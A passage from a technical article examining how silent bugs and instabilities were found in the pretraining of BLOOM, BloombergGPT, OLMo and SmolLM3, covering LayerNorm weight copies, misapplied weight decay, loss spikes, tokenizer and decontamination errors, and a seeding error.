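The first version of the workaround also had a bug. It added up the copies in place, overwriting the stored weight with the sum. With four ranks and a gain of 1, the first pass stores 4 but divides it by 4 before using it, so it calculates with the correct value. The second pass adds up four 4s, stores 16 and calculates with 4. The third calculates with 16. The error grows fourfold per pass until the optimizer next overwrites the weights from their 32-bit copies. BLOOM's smallest batches needed at least 24 forward passes per step, and by the 24th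 the gain would have been about 70 trillion times too large.

This mistake was much easier to notice than the original. A test trained a small model, saved a checkpoint and tried to resume from it. The resumed job crashed at a line in the optimizer that required the gradient norm to be above zero. thomasw21 found the cause and changed the code to copy each weight before adding. The test then stopped again, but only because its earlier part had used up all the data, and thomasw21 prepared to restart the real run.

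stas00 also asked about building an averaging operation into the communication code. thomasw21 thought this would be tricky, because the team would have to write its own rule for passing gradients back through the average, and would save little computation. When four copies contribute equally to an average, each should receive a quarter of the gradient. With AdamW a constant factor like this makes little difference after the first few dozen steps, for the same reason that the clipping bug had done so little to the loss.

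The workaround made the ranks calculate with the same gains, but the stored copies still differed. Once all ranks clipped correctly, the copies would have received nearly the same updates, so the difference between them would have stayed roughly constant until somebody merged them. Some copies may have differed even after a merge, because BigScience warned in its instructions for changing the number of machines that the conversion averages copies and so changes the loss slightly, which wouldn't happen if the copies were identical. BigScience didn't specify which weights were involved, but the LayerNorm workaround would not have covered any other unsplit weights.

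DeepSpeed later had to fix another bug involving split and unsplit weights, this time in the calculation of the gradient norm. *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* explains that the optimizer joined the gradients of both kinds of weights into one long list, so a single label could not show whether the list belonged in the norm.

### A deadlock, and the runs before BLOOM

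BigScience dealt with a different kind of bug on 18 May. The job had hung while measuring the validation loss, as it had before, but this time the engineers recorded what every process was doing. stas00 (2022), in *[valid] deadlock workaround* reports that Daniel Hesslow traced the hang to PyTorch's data loader, where helper processes could end up waiting for each other forever. PyTorch's developers had supposedly fixed this fault already. The team stopped using helper processes for validation but kept them for training, where removing them would have slowed it by about 3 percent. The job was running on the changed code the same day. Hugging Face puts the downtime from problems of this sort at 5 to 10 hours each. That wastes a lot of computing time, but a hung job doesn't keep damaging the weights.

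BigScience's earlier runs had bugs in their measurements and files. In 2021, during the training of its 13-billion-parameter model, the loss jumped from about 2.8 to more than 7. The logged gradient norm was 0.000 both before and during the jump, so one of the main signals for investigating a spike wasn't working. The team never settled on a cause. Later in the run, the logged norm was 17,224.7 and the loss scale was 131,072. Dividing the norm by the loss scale gives 0.13, an ordinary value, so the software had probably started logging the norm without first removing the loss scale. In the same run, files that stored the weights of single layers were ten times too large because the saving function wrote out an entire memory buffer each time. The engineers noticed this from the file sizes, and DeepSpeed's developers fixed it.

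The 104-billion-parameter experiments that followed were very unstable but produced no clearly documented silent bug in the code. BigScience never intended to finish that model, so Hugging Face's verdict that the experiments were a complete failure is a little harsh. According to its notes in *tr8-104B-wide*, the team expected instabilities above 100 billion parameters and chose an unusually wide shape to provoke them. The ratio of the model's width to its number of layers was 512, where 150 to 200 was normal. The team also began logging every step so it could trace a sudden jump in the loss to the text that caused it.

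One setting in these experiments comes close to a bug. The software drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a default the team had not changed. Wider models need smaller initial weights because each output adds up more terms. BigScience writes that training could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team discovered that 0.02 was far too big. For BLOOM, the team set the standard deviation to √(1/(3h)), where h is the model's width, 14,336. This gives 0.0048, about a quarter of the default.

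The team therefore had at least two possible explanations for the failed runs, the initial weights and FP16. It also found that an extra LayerNorm after the word embeddings made training more stable. The team trained BLOOM with changed initial weights, bfloat16 instead of FP16, and the extra LayerNorm from the start, so we can't tell from its smooth run which of these changes were necessary. In the team's experiments, the extra LayerNorm made models worse at tasks for which they had seen no examples. The developers later acknowledged that bfloat16 might have made it unnecessary.

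## BloombergGPT: weight decay applied to the wrong parameters

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a 50-billion-parameter model using BLOOM's architecture. Like BigScience, it found that its optimizer was mishandling LayerNorm weights, and both teams discovered their bugs while investigating something else. BLOOM had looked healthy, but Bloomberg's run was visibly failing, and the bug doesn't explain that failure.

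Bloomberg rented 512 A100 GPUs from Amazon and had 709 billion tokens of text, about half of it financial. According to the paper on the model, *BloombergGPT* (2023), the team had 1.3 million GPU-hours and chose a model small enough to leave about 30 percent of them for failures and restarts. The paper's Training Chronicles appendix describes how the team used that reserve.

### The first run and the order of the data

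In the first run, v0, the team sorted the financial documents by month, starting with 2007. It wanted the model to do best on recent text and to have newer facts override older ones. The validation text came from 2022, so the team expected the gap between training and validation loss to be large at first.

After a week, training and validation loss had almost stopped falling. Validation loss improved little between steps 15,000 and 20,000 and hardly at all afterward. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides for a workshop that May, dates the plateau in training loss to about step 10,000.

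The sorting made these curves hard to interpret. The gap might have closed as training reached newer documents, but waiting would have meant running for many steps with no useful warning signal. The team stopped the run instead, probably near step 26,000. At 32.5 seconds per step, v0 had used about 120,000 GPU-hours, or 9 percent of the budget.

The next run, v1.0, used shuffled data, and its validation loss fell much faster. That suggests the ordering was responsible for the plateau, but the team said it could not tell whether the cause was the ordering or something else. The weight decay bug was probably also present in v0, since shuffling is the only change the team reported between the two runs. The ordering was a deliberate experiment, so it was not a bug even if it did harm.

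### Rising gradients and four attempted rescues

The first sign of trouble in v1.0 was the gradient norm, which began to climb steadily after about 12,000 steps, or four and a half days, with occasional spikes. Some of the spikes coincided with sudden jumps in the validation loss, and the training loss seemed to be flattening again. The team believed the rising gradient norm was causing these problems and tried to stop the rise in four more runs.

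| Run | Starting point | Changes from v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | v1.0 at step 10,800 | peak learning rate cut from 0.0001 to 0.00008 |
| v1.2 | v1.1 at step 20,100 | peak learning rate 0.00006, clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.3 |
| v1.3 | v1.0 at step 10,800 | final layer computed with 32-bit numbers, learning rate unchanged |
| v1.4 | v1.3 at step 12,000 | the changes of v1.2 and v1.3 together |

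The team also changed the shuffling in all four later runs. In v1.0, the software loaded several random blocks of data at a time and mixed the documents within them. The later runs fully shuffled all the text the model had not yet seen.

Each run tested a plausible explanation. A learning rate that is too high can make gradients grow, and tighter clipping limits the damage from large ones. The change to the final layer addressed rounding errors. This layer computes a score for each of 131,072 possible tokens, and v1.0 did this in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits.

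None of the changes worked well enough for the team to continue. The team stopped each attempt when the gradient norm rose as before or showed early signs of doing so. The exact stopping points are not public, but v1.1 lasted about 9,300 steps, or three and a half days, before v1.2 replaced it. Stopping early saved computing time but made the tests weaker, because a run abandoned on early signs might have recovered.

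### One LayerNorm among 141

The team then checked whether a particular part of the model was responsible. It plotted the L2 norm of each component's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights, so that components of different sizes could be compared. Every component followed a similar, harmless trend except the LayerNorm at the input to the first layer. The norm of its gains turned sharply at about step 12,000, a point the team called the elbow, and then rose in a nearly straight line. The gradient norm began to climb at the same time.

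A second plot showed 60 of this LayerNorm's 7,680 gains, those held by one of the 128 pieces the software had split the model into. All 60 shrank until step 11,000 or 12,000 and then grew, so the elbow did not come from a few extreme values.

During this investigation, the team found that its code was applying weight decay to the LayerNorm gains, which it had meant to exempt. The code correctly exempted the biases, the constants that many layers add to their outputs, although the slides by Jiang and colleagues say the decay was misapplied to "all parameters". The error affected about 1.1 million gains, or 0.002 percent of the model's weights.

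The team did not explain what led it to find the faulty setting. Misapplied decay would produce steadily shrinking gains, so the second plot may have prompted someone to check the optimizer. If the team found the bug after all four rescue attempts had begun, and the runs followed one another, the bug had been active for at least eight days of v1 training without any symptom that pointed to it.

### What weight decay does to a gain

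AdamW applies weight decay as an extra term in the update used for BLOOM:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, which was 0.1. *Adam Weight Decay in BERT* reproduces code from BERT, an early Google language model, that also adds λw to the update before multiplying the result by η.

If a gain received no other update, each step would multiply it by 1 − ηλ. At v1.0's peak learning rate of 0.0001, the factor is 0.99999:

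- After 12,000 steps, when the elbow appeared, a gain that started at 1 would be about 0.89.
- After 100,000 steps it would be about 0.37. With the final run's lower peak rate of 0.00006, it would be about 0.55.

These figures assume a constant learning rate, which is nearly right for the first 12,000 steps but not for a whole run. The final run's schedule was designed to lower the rate gradually to a tenth of its peak, averaging about 55 percent of the peak. With the same schedule and a full pass through the data in about 169,000 steps, v1.0's gain would have ended near 0.4.

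Most gains also receive gradients, which can outweigh the decay. For a gain near 1, decay removes 0.1η per step, while a steady gradient moves the gain by nearly η. A gradient update about a tenth that size is therefore enough to offset the decay, but gains with weak or inconsistent gradients shrink.

The bug alone can't explain the elbow. Decay always pulls a positive gain towards zero, so it can account for the fall before step 12,000 but not the rise afterward. The team said the discovery made the elbow "even more confusing". During the rise, the gradients must have been overcoming the decay, and removing it then would, if anything, have let the gains grow slightly faster.

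### Whether the bug did any harm

The usual reason for exempting gains from weight decay is that they start at 1. Most other weights start close to zero (BloombergGPT's had a standard deviation of 0.0066), so decay pulls them back towards where they began, but it pulls a gain towards zero, which would silence one of its layer's signals. Bloomberg's team traced the exemption to BERT, whose code skips any parameter with "LayerNorm" or "bias" in its name. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) describes the practice as especially common with AdamW. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the same exemptions, and *No Second Run* adopted them after abnormal values appeared in its router.

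The evidence that decaying gains is harmful is mixed. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that well-known open implementations differ on whether to decay them. When a gain feeds directly into a weight matrix, the matrix can compensate for any change. If the gain falls from 1 to 0.9, for example, the matching weights can grow by a factor of 1/0.9 and the output stays the same. Their analysis predicts that decay helps here by keeping the gains and the matrix in balance. Nothing directly compensates for changes in the other gains, so decaying them can weaken the layer's output.

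They tested this on models with half a billion parameters. Decay improved the results when applied to gains that feed directly into matrices, but made them worse when applied to the other kind. All 141 LayerNorms in Bloomberg's v1 runs fed directly into matrices, so by this account the bug may have been harmless or slightly beneficial. But the experiments used much smaller models, a different optimizer and a simpler form of LayerNorm, so the result may not carry over.

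*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a much stronger effect. Its models correctly answered between 80 and 97 percent of one set of logic problems when weight decay was applied to all parameters, but did no better than guessing when the normalization parameters were exempt. These were specialized models for a narrow task, so BloombergGPT would not be expected to have failed in the same way, but the result suggests that exempting gains is not always safe.

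Bloomberg's error still counts as a bug, because the code did something the team had not intended. Unintended decay had a clearer effect in *PolyGLU* (2026), a language model that learns preferences among several activation functions. These preferences started at zero and were supposed to move away from it, but the code grouped them with ordinary weight matrices because both were two-dimensional, and decay kept pulling them back toward zero. The developers noticed at about step 10,000, halfway through training. They moved the preferences to the exempt group, kept the optimizer's running averages and continued without a spike in the loss. Bloomberg could probably have corrected its decay setting from a checkpoint in much the same way, but it restarted from scratch because it could not stop the gradient growth.

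### Eleven changes at the restart

After the four failed attempts, the team judged v1 unsalvageable and began v2.0 with settings chosen for stability. Wu and colleagues describe the new recipe as v1.4's four changes plus seven more. The four were the lower learning rate, tighter clipping, 32-bit final layer and full shuffling. The seven new changes were:

- no weight decay on LayerNorm gains
- a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the data
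- an extra LayerNorm after the word embeddings, which BLOOM had used and Bloomberg had left out
- smaller starting weights in the matrices that write each layer's results back into the model
- a longer learning-rate warm-up, of 1,800 steps
- a rescaling of the attention calculation, originally meant to keep FP16 numbers in range
- batches of half the normal size for the first 7,200 steps

The team also began tracking the gains in the first two LayerNorms. The gains and the gradient norm stayed smooth. Training ran for about 42 days, to step 115,500, with one restart because Amazon's platform limited job length.

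The team said they couldn't tell from v2.0's success which change mattered. The failure of v1.4 rules out little. Its four changes didn't fix weights that had already trained for more than 10,000 steps with the old settings, but they might have been enough in a new run. To test one change properly, the team would have had to train past the elbow again. Each 12,000-step test would have taken about 55,000 GPU-hours, or 4 percent of the budget.

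Later work offers a better candidate explanation than weight decay. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) shows that as gradients pass backward through a LayerNorm, they are multiplied by roughly 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the LayerNorm's input. In v1.0, the word embeddings entering the first layer had an initial standard deviation of about 0.0066, so the factor started at about 150. A LayerNorm after the embeddings brings σ close to 1 before the first layer.

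Takase and colleagues found that training was stable when the values in the embeddings were large enough and those in each layer's matrices started small enough. In their tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with small embedding values diverged at about step 13,000. Bloomberg's v1 runs lacked both remedies, and v2.0 added them. Missing embedding normalization would also matter most in the layer with the elbow.

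This makes the initial scales a plausible cause of Bloomberg's rising gradients, though that is an inference. The embeddings' size changes during training, so the factor of 150 applies only at the start. The analysis also doesn't explain why the gains shrank for 12,000 steps and then grew.

### How the final run ended

About 48 days into v2.0, the team noticed that the validation loss had not improved for a week. The training loss had flattened too. The team considered raising the learning rate, in case the model was stuck, but decided to lower it, partly because that had helped with OPT-175B. It went back to step 115,500, discarding 17,700 steps, and reshuffled the remaining data.

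The team also questioned its validation set, because all of that text came from July 2022, while the training text ended in June. It therefore made a second set from 105 million tokens at the end of the training data. Between steps 115,500 and 133,200, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 8.30 to 8.35 on the July text but fell from 8.43 to 8.38 on the new set, so the model was still improving slightly on text from the training period. However, its score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 38.8 to 37.0 percent, so the choice of validation month probably wasn't the whole problem.

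A lower learning rate brought a sudden improvement that soon leveled off. The team then tried still lower rates, with and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the model during training. It also cut weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01, in case decay was limiting the weights, and got almost exactly the same loss curve. This was a weak test because, at the peak learning rate of 0.00002 used in that attempt, the original setting would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by at most 2 percent in 10,000 steps.

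Every attempt ended in a plateau. The team stopped at step 146,000 and chose the checkpoint from step 139,200 as the final model, which had trained on 569 billion tokens, about 80 percent of the data. The team was near the end of its computing budget and thought the unused data might be useful for later training. It never established why the model had stopped improving, and acknowledged that much longer training might have helped.

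## OLMo: what successive reports disclose

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, has trained several generations of a model called OLMo. Between generations it tested suspected causes of problems separately, whereas Bloomberg trained one model and lacked the resources to find out which of its changes had mattered. Ai2 also publishes the training code, the data, the logged curves and many of the checkpoints. Even so, its three main reports describe only a handful of programming errors, and they do not give the number of tokens trained before someone noticed each one.

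### The first OLMo

In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) describe models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each trained on at least two trillion tokens. They report no bugs, but they explain in the limitations section that a page limit kept them from documenting things like runs that diverged or failed to learn. We therefore don't know how many runs failed, or whether a bug caused any of the failures.

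The first OLMo models used a form of LayerNorm without gains, which Groeneveld and colleagues considered the safest and fastest option. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on the next generation, gives another reason for the same choice in the April 2024 version, which was to avoid bugs in the libraries Ai2 was using. It doesn't name the libraries or describe the bugs. The workaround probably did little harm, since the report's tests showed no difference between this LayerNorm and the one adopted for OLMo 2.

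Ai2 also trained the first 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on AMD chips and once on 216 Nvidia A100s. By two trillion tokens, the two versions had nearly identical benchmark scores. A serious fault in one chip maker's software would probably have shown up as a gap between the two runs, but a mistake in Ai2's own code would have affected both.

### Tracing the spikes

In the April 2024 version of OLMo, the loss spiked occasionally and the gradient norm spiked more often. The gradient norm also rose slowly over the whole run. Larger models spiked more. Walsh and colleagues concluded that the spikes and the rising norm would eventually make training diverge and prevent larger models from being trained.

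Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, looked for causes in the saved checkpoints of the July 2024 version. He passed 500 documents through each checkpoint and recorded the activations. Typical activations shrank during training, especially in the early layers, while a few grew very large. He counted ten of these outliers at the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into numbers. He suggested that both trends might be destabilizing the run, but did not test this by changing the training.

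For OLMo 2, Ai2 did run such tests. To compare spiky curves, Walsh and colleagues defined a spike score, the percentage of values in a series that lie at least seven standard deviations from the rolling average of the last 1,000. A score of 0.40 means about four steps in every thousand were spikes. The score responds only to sudden changes. When the gradient norm rises slowly, the rolling average rises with it and the score can stay at zero. A bug like the one that made BLOOM's LayerNorm copies diverge would probably not have raised the score either.

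The team first looked at the batches where spikes occurred. Many contained a short sequence of tokens repeated over and over. However, the same text could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or stop causing spikes after the data was reshuffled, and similar text appeared in batches that trained normally. Ai2 removed every document with 32 or more repeats of a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens. As a further safeguard, its training code now detects such passages and excludes them from the loss. In a test, this eliminated many of the gradient spikes but did not affect the slow rise.

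This was a fault in the data, since the software handled the text as intended. The team found another data fault by reading samples of the code in its dataset. Some were binary files or long lists of numbers, which the team filtered out before training.

### Initialization, epsilon and embeddings

Three other causes were settings. One was the scale of the starting weights. In the April 2024 version, Ai2 gave deeper layers smaller starting weights. In a model of width d, the standard deviation was 1/√d for matrices that read a layer's input and 1/√(2dk) for those that write the output of layer k. With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the standard deviation of the output weights fell from about 0.011 in the first layer to 0.002 in the last. For OLMo 2, Ai2 used a standard deviation of 0.02 for all weights.

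It compared the two schemes before any training, by passing 50 documents through freshly initialized models and calculating a growth exponent:

λ = (1/L) · log(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖)

Here L is the number of layers, and v and v′ are the average activations at the first and last layer. The team made the same calculation for gradients. Signals keep their size through the network when λ is 0, but would grow about 25-fold over 32 layers if λ were 0.1. The new scheme's λ was closer to zero at every width tested.

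The team then tested the new scheme in training. They shortened the learning-rate warm-up so that spikes would appear quickly under the old scheme, then swapped in the new one. The loss spikes disappeared, and the gradient norm's spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03. The model learned slightly more slowly, which Ai2 made up for with other settings.

BigScience had blamed this same value, 0.02, for the early failures of its 104-billion-parameter experiments, so whether it works seems to depend on the model. OLMo 2's models are much narrower than BLOOM. They also normalize the output of each attention and feed-forward block, which should make the size of the output weights matter less. This normalization was one of the changes made for stability. Combined with a second normalization inside the attention calculation, it lowered the spike score from 0.108 to 0.069, although neither worked well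 alone.

Epsilon (ε) is the small constant that AdamW adds to √v before dividing by the sum. Groeneveld and colleagues had used 10⁻⁵. PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸, but some popular training code uses the larger value. The difference matters because each weight's gradient is tiny in a large model. If a gradient norm of 1 is spread evenly over 7 billion weights, each weight's gradient is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly the size of the larger ε. With that value, AdamW takes only about 55 percent of the step it would take without ε, while with 10⁻⁸ it takes almost the full step. In Ai2's test, the smaller value made the loss fall faster and the gradient norm settle sooner, at a permanently lower level. Walsh and colleagues give no spike score for this change.

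The last of these settings was weight decay on the embeddings. OLMo's decay setting was 0.1, the same as BloombergGPT's. An embedding that received no other update would lose 95 percent of its size in 100,000 steps at the first 7-billion-parameter model's peak learning rate of 0.0003. Small embeddings cause large gradients in the early layers, by the mechanism Takase and colleagues described. Ai2 tried their remedies but found that these slowed learning, so it exempted the embeddings from decay instead. The spike score was 0.16 with decay and 0.092 without.

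This makes it somewhat more plausible that small embeddings caused BloombergGPT's rising gradients. Ai2 chose to decay its embeddings and later decided against it, so its setting wasn't a bug.

Even separate tests can be misleading if they are short. When Ai2 compared two learning rates, the higher rate gave a lower loss until well past 200 billion tokens, after which the lower rate did better.

### Two versions of the same loss

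The nearest thing to a silent bug in OLMo 2's pretraining involved an extra term in the loss. A language model gives each possible token a score xᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^xᵢ by Z, the sum of all these exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score changes Z but none of the probabilities, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the scores from drifting upward. Z-loss adds c · (log Z)² to discourage this. (Walsh and colleagues give c as 10⁻⁴ in one place and 10⁻⁵ in another.)

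Ai2 had two implementations of the loss, an optimized one from the Flash Attention library and its own in plain PyTorch. Both calculated the same value, but they behaved differently in the backward pass, which produces the gradients, and the curves of the two runs separated. The team suspected a difference in numerical precision but did not confirm it.

Low precision could cause this. With z-loss, the gradient for score xᵢ is pᵢ(1 + 2c log Z) − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. If c is 10⁻⁴ and log Z is 10, the factor in parentheses is 1.002. Rounded to bfloat16, it becomes 1, so z-loss no longer affects training, although the logged loss still includes it. This is only an illustration, because Ai2 did not identify the operation responsible.

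Part of a training run had continued with the PyTorch version as a separate fork. In the team's experiments, the mismatch did not affect the ordinary loss or the benchmark scores. Ai2 still abandoned the fork out of caution and retrained from the point where it had split off. Walsh and colleagues don't specify which model this was, how many tokens the fork had processed or how soon anyone noticed, so we can't calculate a detection delay. Since the ordinary loss looked normal, someone was presumably watching another curve, perhaps z-loss itself, and could compare it with the original run.

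Both versions would have passed a test that compared only the losses. The course notes on OPT-175B recommend also comparing gradients, which would have exposed the difference in a single step.

### A tokenizer that changed after pretraining

Ai2 found a clearer error after releasing the first OLMo 2 chat models. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, first splits the text by a set of rules, for example at spaces. The base models used custom rules, but the software for the later training stages lost them, so the chat models were trained on text that could be split differently from the pretraining text.

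The training curves did not reveal this. During reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for correct answers, the faulty 13-billion-parameter model's rewards and benchmark scores both rose. Walsh and colleagues write that the issue "came to our attention" soon after the release, but they don't say who raised it or exactly when. By then, all of the chat training had been done with the mistake in place. Ai2 retrained the chat models and relabeled the old ones as previews. It also published a comparison of the two tokenizer files that clearly shows the missing rules. Making the same comparison before training would have caught the error in minutes.

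### OLMo 3 and its data

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the reported faults concern midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage after the main pretraining, and Ai2 found them before settling on the final data.

The team wrote a program to remove benchmark questions from the training text, since a model that has seen the questions gets misleading scores. The program samples short word sequences from each document, and when one matches a benchmark, it checks the surrounding text for more matches. The first version did not work for the reading test SQuAD v2 because of an error in preparing the data. It also mishandled DROP, another reading test, which pairs short questions with long passages. The team fixed both problems by checking questions, answers and passages separately.

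The corrected program found entire test or validation sets in the training data, many of them in public collections such as Flan and Nemotron. To measure the effect, Ai2 trained the model on the midtraining data with and without the leaked sets. Removing them noticeably lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and a mathematics test. The score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose, perhaps because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

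Ai2 had already filtered Flan for OLMo 2. It started from the same subset for OLMo 3, but then removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples from Flan and other sources. The older filter probably missed many of them. If so, part of OLMo 2 7B's rise on DROP during midtraining, from 40.7 to 60.8, may have come from training on that type of question. Ettinger and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and training examples are a milder problem than leaked test questions.

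Short trial runs also prevented a formatting mistake. Ai2 considered including the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends in a chat. In a trial with these tokens, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because the model had begun to print them in its answers, and the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02, so the tokens had caused the failure and Ai2 left them out.

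The report is much less detailed about interruptions. At the stated speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, the 32-billion-parameter model's 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining should have taken about 32,500 GPU-days. The run took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 GPU-days. Roughly a fifth of the GPU time therefore went to crashes, restarts and slow running, and the report doesn't separate these.

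### Release notes and the list of faults

Some errors appear only in the code's release notes. Ai2's *Releases* page for Open Instruct, its post-training software, includes a fix for a major bug in which ZeRO-2 discarded gradients. ZeRO-2 saves memory by dividing the gradients and the optimizer's records among the GPUs. The bug occurred during gradient accumulation, when the software adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. If only the last of four batches counted, for example, the model would learn from a quarter of the data. AdamW would still take steps of about the usual size, so the loss could keep falling, though more noisily.

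The notes don't state which models the bug affected or how long it had been there. They are dated 2 March with no year, but the year is probably 2026, because they announce a feature that Ettinger and colleagues had described as unfinished.

The table sorts the faults and unexplained problems in these documents.

| Problem | Kind | What drew attention | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library bugs affecting LayerNorm | implementation error | not stated | used LayerNorm without gains |
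| Repeated sequences in text | data fault | batches at spikes | filtered and masked for OLMo 2 |
| Binary and numeric files in code data | data fault | manual inspection | filtered |
| Old initialization, ε of 10⁻⁵, decay on embeddings | poor settings | spikes and rising gradient norm | changed for OLMo 2 |
| Z-loss mismatch | probable implementation error | diverging curves | fork discarded and retrained |
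| Wrong order of machines in the communication library | configuration error | tests of the new clusters | fixed |
| Lost tokenizer rules | implementation error | not stated, after release | chat models retrained |
| Minor bugs in an instruction-following test | implementation error | not stated | fixed, making older scores not exactly comparable |
| Decontamination missed SQuAD v2 and DROP | implementation error | not stated | fixed before the final data mix |
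| Benchmark questions in midtraining data | data fault | decontamination program | removed |
| ZeRO-2 discarding gradients | implementation error | not stated | patched, affected models not named |
| Weak results from OLMo 2 1B | unexplained | benchmark scores | released with the problem noted |
| Unstable reinforcement learning of OLMo 3 32B | unexplained instability | not stated | at least a day of training lost |

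The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 26.9 on MMLU after training on four trillion tokens, where random guessing would score 25. Walsh and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to learn efficiently from this data. Larger models trained with the same recipe did well, which is evidence against a bug in the recipe.

### What outsiders can check

For the first OLMo, Ai2 released more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and tools that reconstruct the exact batch for any step. Someone who sees a spike in the published curves can read the text the model was processing at that step. With the optimizer state, they could also load the previous checkpoint and repeat the steps leading up to the spike. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for OLMo 3 7B, 1,000 steps at the first OLMo's batch size would take about six days on a single H100.

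*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a new training run of OLMo-2-1B with several experiments mixed into the data. The researchers compared its loss and gradient norm with those of Ai2's original run and found very similar patterns throughout. In a separate test of the first ten steps, reshuffling the data changed the curves more than adding the experiments did. The comparison gives later teams a standard for how closely two sound runs should agree. It would reveal a serious fault in one of the runs, but not a mistake in code that both used, since the curves would remain just as similar.

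Most outside work on the checkpoints has other aims. Heineman's *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (2026) lists uses such as tracing a model's behavior to its training data and studying how it acquires and forgets knowledge. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) is an example of the second use. It covers 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 20 of OLMo 3 7B, and all its main experiments took about six hours on Apple hardware.

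The open record also shows an error in that study, which equates the 1.4 million steps of OLMo 3 7B with about 10 trillion tokens. At 4.2 million tokens per batch, those steps come to 5.93 trillion tokens, the figure Ettinger and colleagues give.

Users also report faults in the code. In spring 2024, Ai2's *Issues* page listed a checkpoint file that would not open and a job that would not train beyond one pass through the data. Both problems stop the work, so the user can't miss them. Ai2 has since replaced that code with a new library, *OLMo-core*, which has its own changelog, so anyone tracing an old bug has to search several sets of records. The lost tokenizer rules are the only error in a released OLMo model that an outsider may have caught, but Ai2 has not said whether the warning came from a user or its own staff.

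## SmolLM3: a seeding error found after one trillion tokens

The z-loss mismatch in OLMo 2 appeared as a gap between two runs that should have matched. Hugging Face used a looser comparison to catch a more damaging error in SmolLM3, its three-billion-parameter model of 2025. After one trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on benchmarks than a predecessor little more than half its size. This happened because each copy of the model was split across two GPUs, and both had generated their starting weights from the same random seed. The team corrected the seeds and restarted training from scratch.

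*SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's announcement of the model, reports a training run of 11.2 trillion tokens, in batches of 2.36 million, on 384 H100 GPUs. Tensor parallelism spread each copy of the model over two GPUs, so there were 192 copies. A developer said in the comments that the model did not fit on a single GPU during training without ZeRO or other memory-saving methods, and that splitting it in two hardly affected the speed. At the speed the team expected, the whole run would take 24 days and the first trillion tokens a little over two.

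### Falling throughput and a noisy loss

The team had other problems to solve first. Within hours of the launch, throughput fell steeply, which had not happened in any trial run. The engineers suspected the hardware and found that the steep drop coincided with spikes in disk read times. The 24 terabytes of training text were on a shared storage system that keeps frequently used files local and moves others to slower remote storage. The system was nearly full and had begun moving parts of the dataset to remote storage during training.

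The engineers copied the dataset to every machine's own disks. But a replacement for a failed machine would arrive without the data, and copying it took three hours from remote storage or an hour and a half from another machine. They therefore kept a spare machine with the data already loaded and used it for evaluations until it was needed.

Throughput still dropped sharply at times. The team could reproduce the drops on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. The only remaining difference from the trial runs was the planned number of steps. When the team reduced it from 3.2 million to 32,000, the drops became smaller. They then found that the data loader, the code that feeds text to the GPUs, was building an index that grew with the number of steps and took up more and more shared memory. Their previous model had used a different loader without trouble, so they copied that one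 into the new code, and the drops stopped.

But the replacement loader made the loss noisier because it read the sequences in each document in order, so a single long, low-quality code file could dominate a batch. The team recognized the symptom from a similar shuffling bug it had found a few years earlier. It shuffled the sequences on disk, which took about an hour, and left the loader unchanged. After the relaunch, throughput was steady and the loss curve was smooth.

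### A larger model behind a smaller one

For two days, the logs showed no sign of a problem. At around one trillion tokens, or about 424,000 steps, the team compared SmolLM3's benchmark scores with those of its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, SmolLM2 (Ben Allal, Lozhkov et al., *SmolLM2*, 2025). The team had kept intermediate checkpoints from the older run, so it could match the two models by amount of training. SmolLM3 scored lower, despite having more parameters and what the team considered a better mixture of data. Its scores were still rising, but more slowly than they should have.

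Hugging Face writes in its account of the discovery that SmolLM3 was performing worse than the smaller model, but in its explanation of the restart that the two were performing similarly and leveling off at similar points. Benchmark scores are noisy enough that both descriptions could be fair. In both, SmolLM3 had lost the whole advantage that its larger size should have given it.

This would have been harder to detect from the loss curve. SmolLM3 used a different tokenizer from SmolLM2, and loss, the average error per token, is not comparable between models that split text into different tokens. The training data had changed too. SmolLM3's loss curve had a healthy shape, but the team had no earlier run to indicate how low the loss should be after a trillion tokens. Benchmark scores could be compared because both models were tested on the same questions.

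Even this comparison revealed the error only because the error was large. The team expected SmolLM3 to be ahead but could not know by exactly how much. If a bug had reduced its lead by a third, SmolLM3 would still have been ahead, and the team would probably have continued the run.

### Narrowing down the cause

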